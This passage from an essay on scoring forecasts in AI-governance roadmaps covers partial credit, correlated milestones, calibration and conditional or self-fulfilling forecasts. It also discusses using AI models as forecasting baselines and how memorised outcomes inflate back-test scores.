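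The researchers also recorded why they gave each grade. For partial results, they distinguished topics where only some of the listed items had happened from topics whose definition was unclear. A topic could fail for technical, social or cost reasons, because nobody needed it any more, or because something else had replaced it. For example, experts in the fifth survey expected an international ISDN network, a digital telephone system, by 2004, but other technology overtook it. A treaty could also become unnecessary if chip makers and governments found another way to enforce the same limits. The grader should still mark the treaty forecast as not met and record the reason separately.

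Splitting a milestone before grading removes most of the need for partial credit. For example, "The UN adopts a framework with independent oversight" can become one milestone for the framework and another for the oversight. Grading partial success as 0.5 changes what the author's forecast means. An author who expects a 40% chance of full success, 40% of partial success and 20% of failure gets the best expected Brier score by forecasting 0.6. That is her expected grade, not the probability of full success (40%) or of at least partial success (80%).

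### Milestones that fail together

When one election decides half of a roadmap's milestones, a gambler can easily outscore an honest forecaster. Suppose ten milestones will all happen if one party wins and all fail if it loses, and its chance of winning is 50%. An honest forecaster gives each milestone 50% and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who gives each one 100% scores 0 if the party wins and 1 if it loses. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but he still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If a second gambler gives each milestone 0%, one of the two gamblers is certain to finish first with a perfect score.

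Paleka and colleagues warn that rankings of AI forecasters can reward this kind of bet. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest for human forecasters, who admitted to arranging his answers to maximise his chance of winning. Similarly, the roadmap people remember as uncannily accurate may be the luckiest of many bold ones.

If *n* milestones all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is about as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent milestones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30 tests of the White House accord are about as informative as two independent ones. A grader can account for this by grouping milestones that share a cause, averaging the scores within each group and then averaging the groups. Scoring roadmaps from different years helps more, because different elections and crises affect them.

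### Calibration with a handful of milestones

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes more milestones than most roadmaps contain. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events an 80% chance, there is still a 12% chance that six or fewer will happen. If an overconfident forecaster says 80% when the true chance is 60%, at least eight of the ten will still happen 17% of the time. A grader needs about 36 events forecast at 80% to have an 80% chance of telling the two forecasters apart at the usual 5% significance level.

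The invented roadmap had two such events, and both failed. If the roadmap was calibrated and the events were independent, the chance of both failing was 4%. But both depended on the EU finishing documents on time, so the failures were probably linked. If the events were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance would be 20%.

A forecaster who knows very little can also be well calibrated. Paleka and colleagues imagine an election for pope with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others looks less well calibrated, because 20% of her 10% forecasts came true and none of her 0.5% forecasts did. But her forecast is more useful, and it has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better).

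### Forecasts whose condition never occurs

A grader should mark a conditional forecast void if its trigger, such as the AI accident in the US–China example, never occurs. Counting it as a success would reward authors for attaching wild predictions to unlikely events, and counting it as a failure would punish caution. Leaving void forecasts out of the score doesn't distort authors' incentives, as long as they can't influence whether the trigger occurs.

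Conditional forecasts can leave a grader little to score, because each one is void if its condition doesn't occur. If a roadmap has ten of them and each condition has an independent 20% chance of occurring, the grader can expect to score two and has an 11% chance of scoring none. For a forecast that an accident would lead to a treaty, an author can prevent this by giving three numbers: the chance of the accident, the chance of a treaty if it happens, and the chance of a treaty over a similar period if it doesn't. The grader can then always score the first number and one of the other two. She still can't tell from a single case whether an accident changes the chance of a treaty.

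### Roadmaps that change what they predict

The case for the Brier score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but a prominent roadmap might. If officials read that a new agency will probably open in 2028, they may budget for it, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. A warning can also be self-defeating. Someone who predicted in 2024 that the EU's duties for high-risk AI would begin without the necessary standards was wrong about the duties, possibly because lawmakers took such warnings seriously.

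Even under a proper score, a forecaster who influences an event can get a better expected score by misstating its chance, because her statement can make the outcome more certain. Suppose that when an official says *p*, the chance of the event becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*, because governments work harder on things they expect to succeed. If she says 50%, the chance becomes 50%, so her statement is accurate and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says 100%, the chance rises to only 80%, so she has overstated it, but her expected score improves to 0.20. If she says 0%, the chance becomes 20% and her expected score is also 0.20.

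Japan's surveys have this problem by design. According to NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), an introduction to the twelfth survey by the government institute that runs it, the results are meant to inform policy and help set research goals. Some topics may therefore have come true because the survey attracted money to them, and we can't tell how many from the realisation rates.

An author can reduce the problem by sealing some forecasts, since nobody can act on a forecast they haven't read. She publishes a digital fingerprint of the file first and releases the text after the deadline, so readers can verify that she hasn't changed it. For a public roadmap, a grader can look for officials who cite it and check whether similar milestones that the author left out happened just as often. Neither check is conclusive, since authors tend to include the milestones that were already attracting attention.

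### AI forecasters as a baseline

Prediction markets and groups of experienced forecasters cover few governance milestones. An AI model can estimate the probability of each one within minutes, so its forecasts could be a better baseline than a flat 10% if they are good enough.

Metaculus has compared teams of AI bots with ten of its professional forecasters since 2024. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. The ten best bots, combined into a team, scored −1.25 points per question against the professionals over 99 questions (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where 0 means equal performance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons.

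The gap was smaller still in the summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, far too close to zero to show which team was better. Metaculus cautioned after the spring tournament that such a result doesn't prove a tie, because 99 questions can't rule out a modest advantage for either side. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

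In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar but more disputed result on the institute's own test. Superforecasters are people with outstanding forecasting records. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, replied that 442 of the 527 forecasters on that test had done worse than the market price they were shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it after correcting for the number tested. Copying the market price is therefore a demanding baseline for any milestone that has an active market.

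These comparisons mostly concern the near future. The spring questions, for instance, all resolved between January and May 2026. The comparisons support using AI models as a baseline for next year's deadlines, but they are weak evidence for doing the same with a treaty in 2035.

### Back-testing and the model that already knows

Waiting for new milestones to fall due is slow, so researchers often back-test by asking a model to forecast past events as if it were still, say, January 2024. A grader could use this method to test whether a good forecaster would have foreseen the delay to the EU's high-risk duties, but the model's training data may already include news of the delay.

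Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve this, and restricting its internet search to old pages may not either. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became famous only during the pandemic. The selection of questions can also reveal answers. If a back-test run in December 2026 already has an answer to the question "Will this treaty be in force by the end of 2030?", that answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way.

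A common check for memorised outcomes compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A model fails if it scores better on the earlier events. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five failed, even though they could not have memorised any of the answers. A model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, so its forecasts are worse for later events. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from memorisation.

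Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort the score. In one account of this effect, memory moves a forecast part of the way from the probability the model would otherwise have given towards the true outcome. Suppose a model would have given the EU's duties an 80% chance of starting on time, but a partial memory of the postponement lowers its forecast to 40%. Its squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16, so moving halfway to the true outcome removes 75% of the error. The distortion is largest for events that surprised forecasters and received a lot of coverage, which are often the ones a grader most wants to test.

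Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to measure the inflation. The first is to check for a sudden jump in scores exactly at a known cutoff, since genuine knowledge should fade gradually. The second is to compare the model with a similar one whose training data end before the events in question. Both need far more questions than a typical roadmap contains.

A grader can avoid the problem by using only roadmap milestones that come due after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues treat the release date as a safe limit on what a model can know, as long as nobody later adds news to its instructions. For example, in December 2026 a grader could ask several models for the chance that the AI convention will be in force by the end of 2027, save their answers with the roadmap's, and score them all in January 2028.
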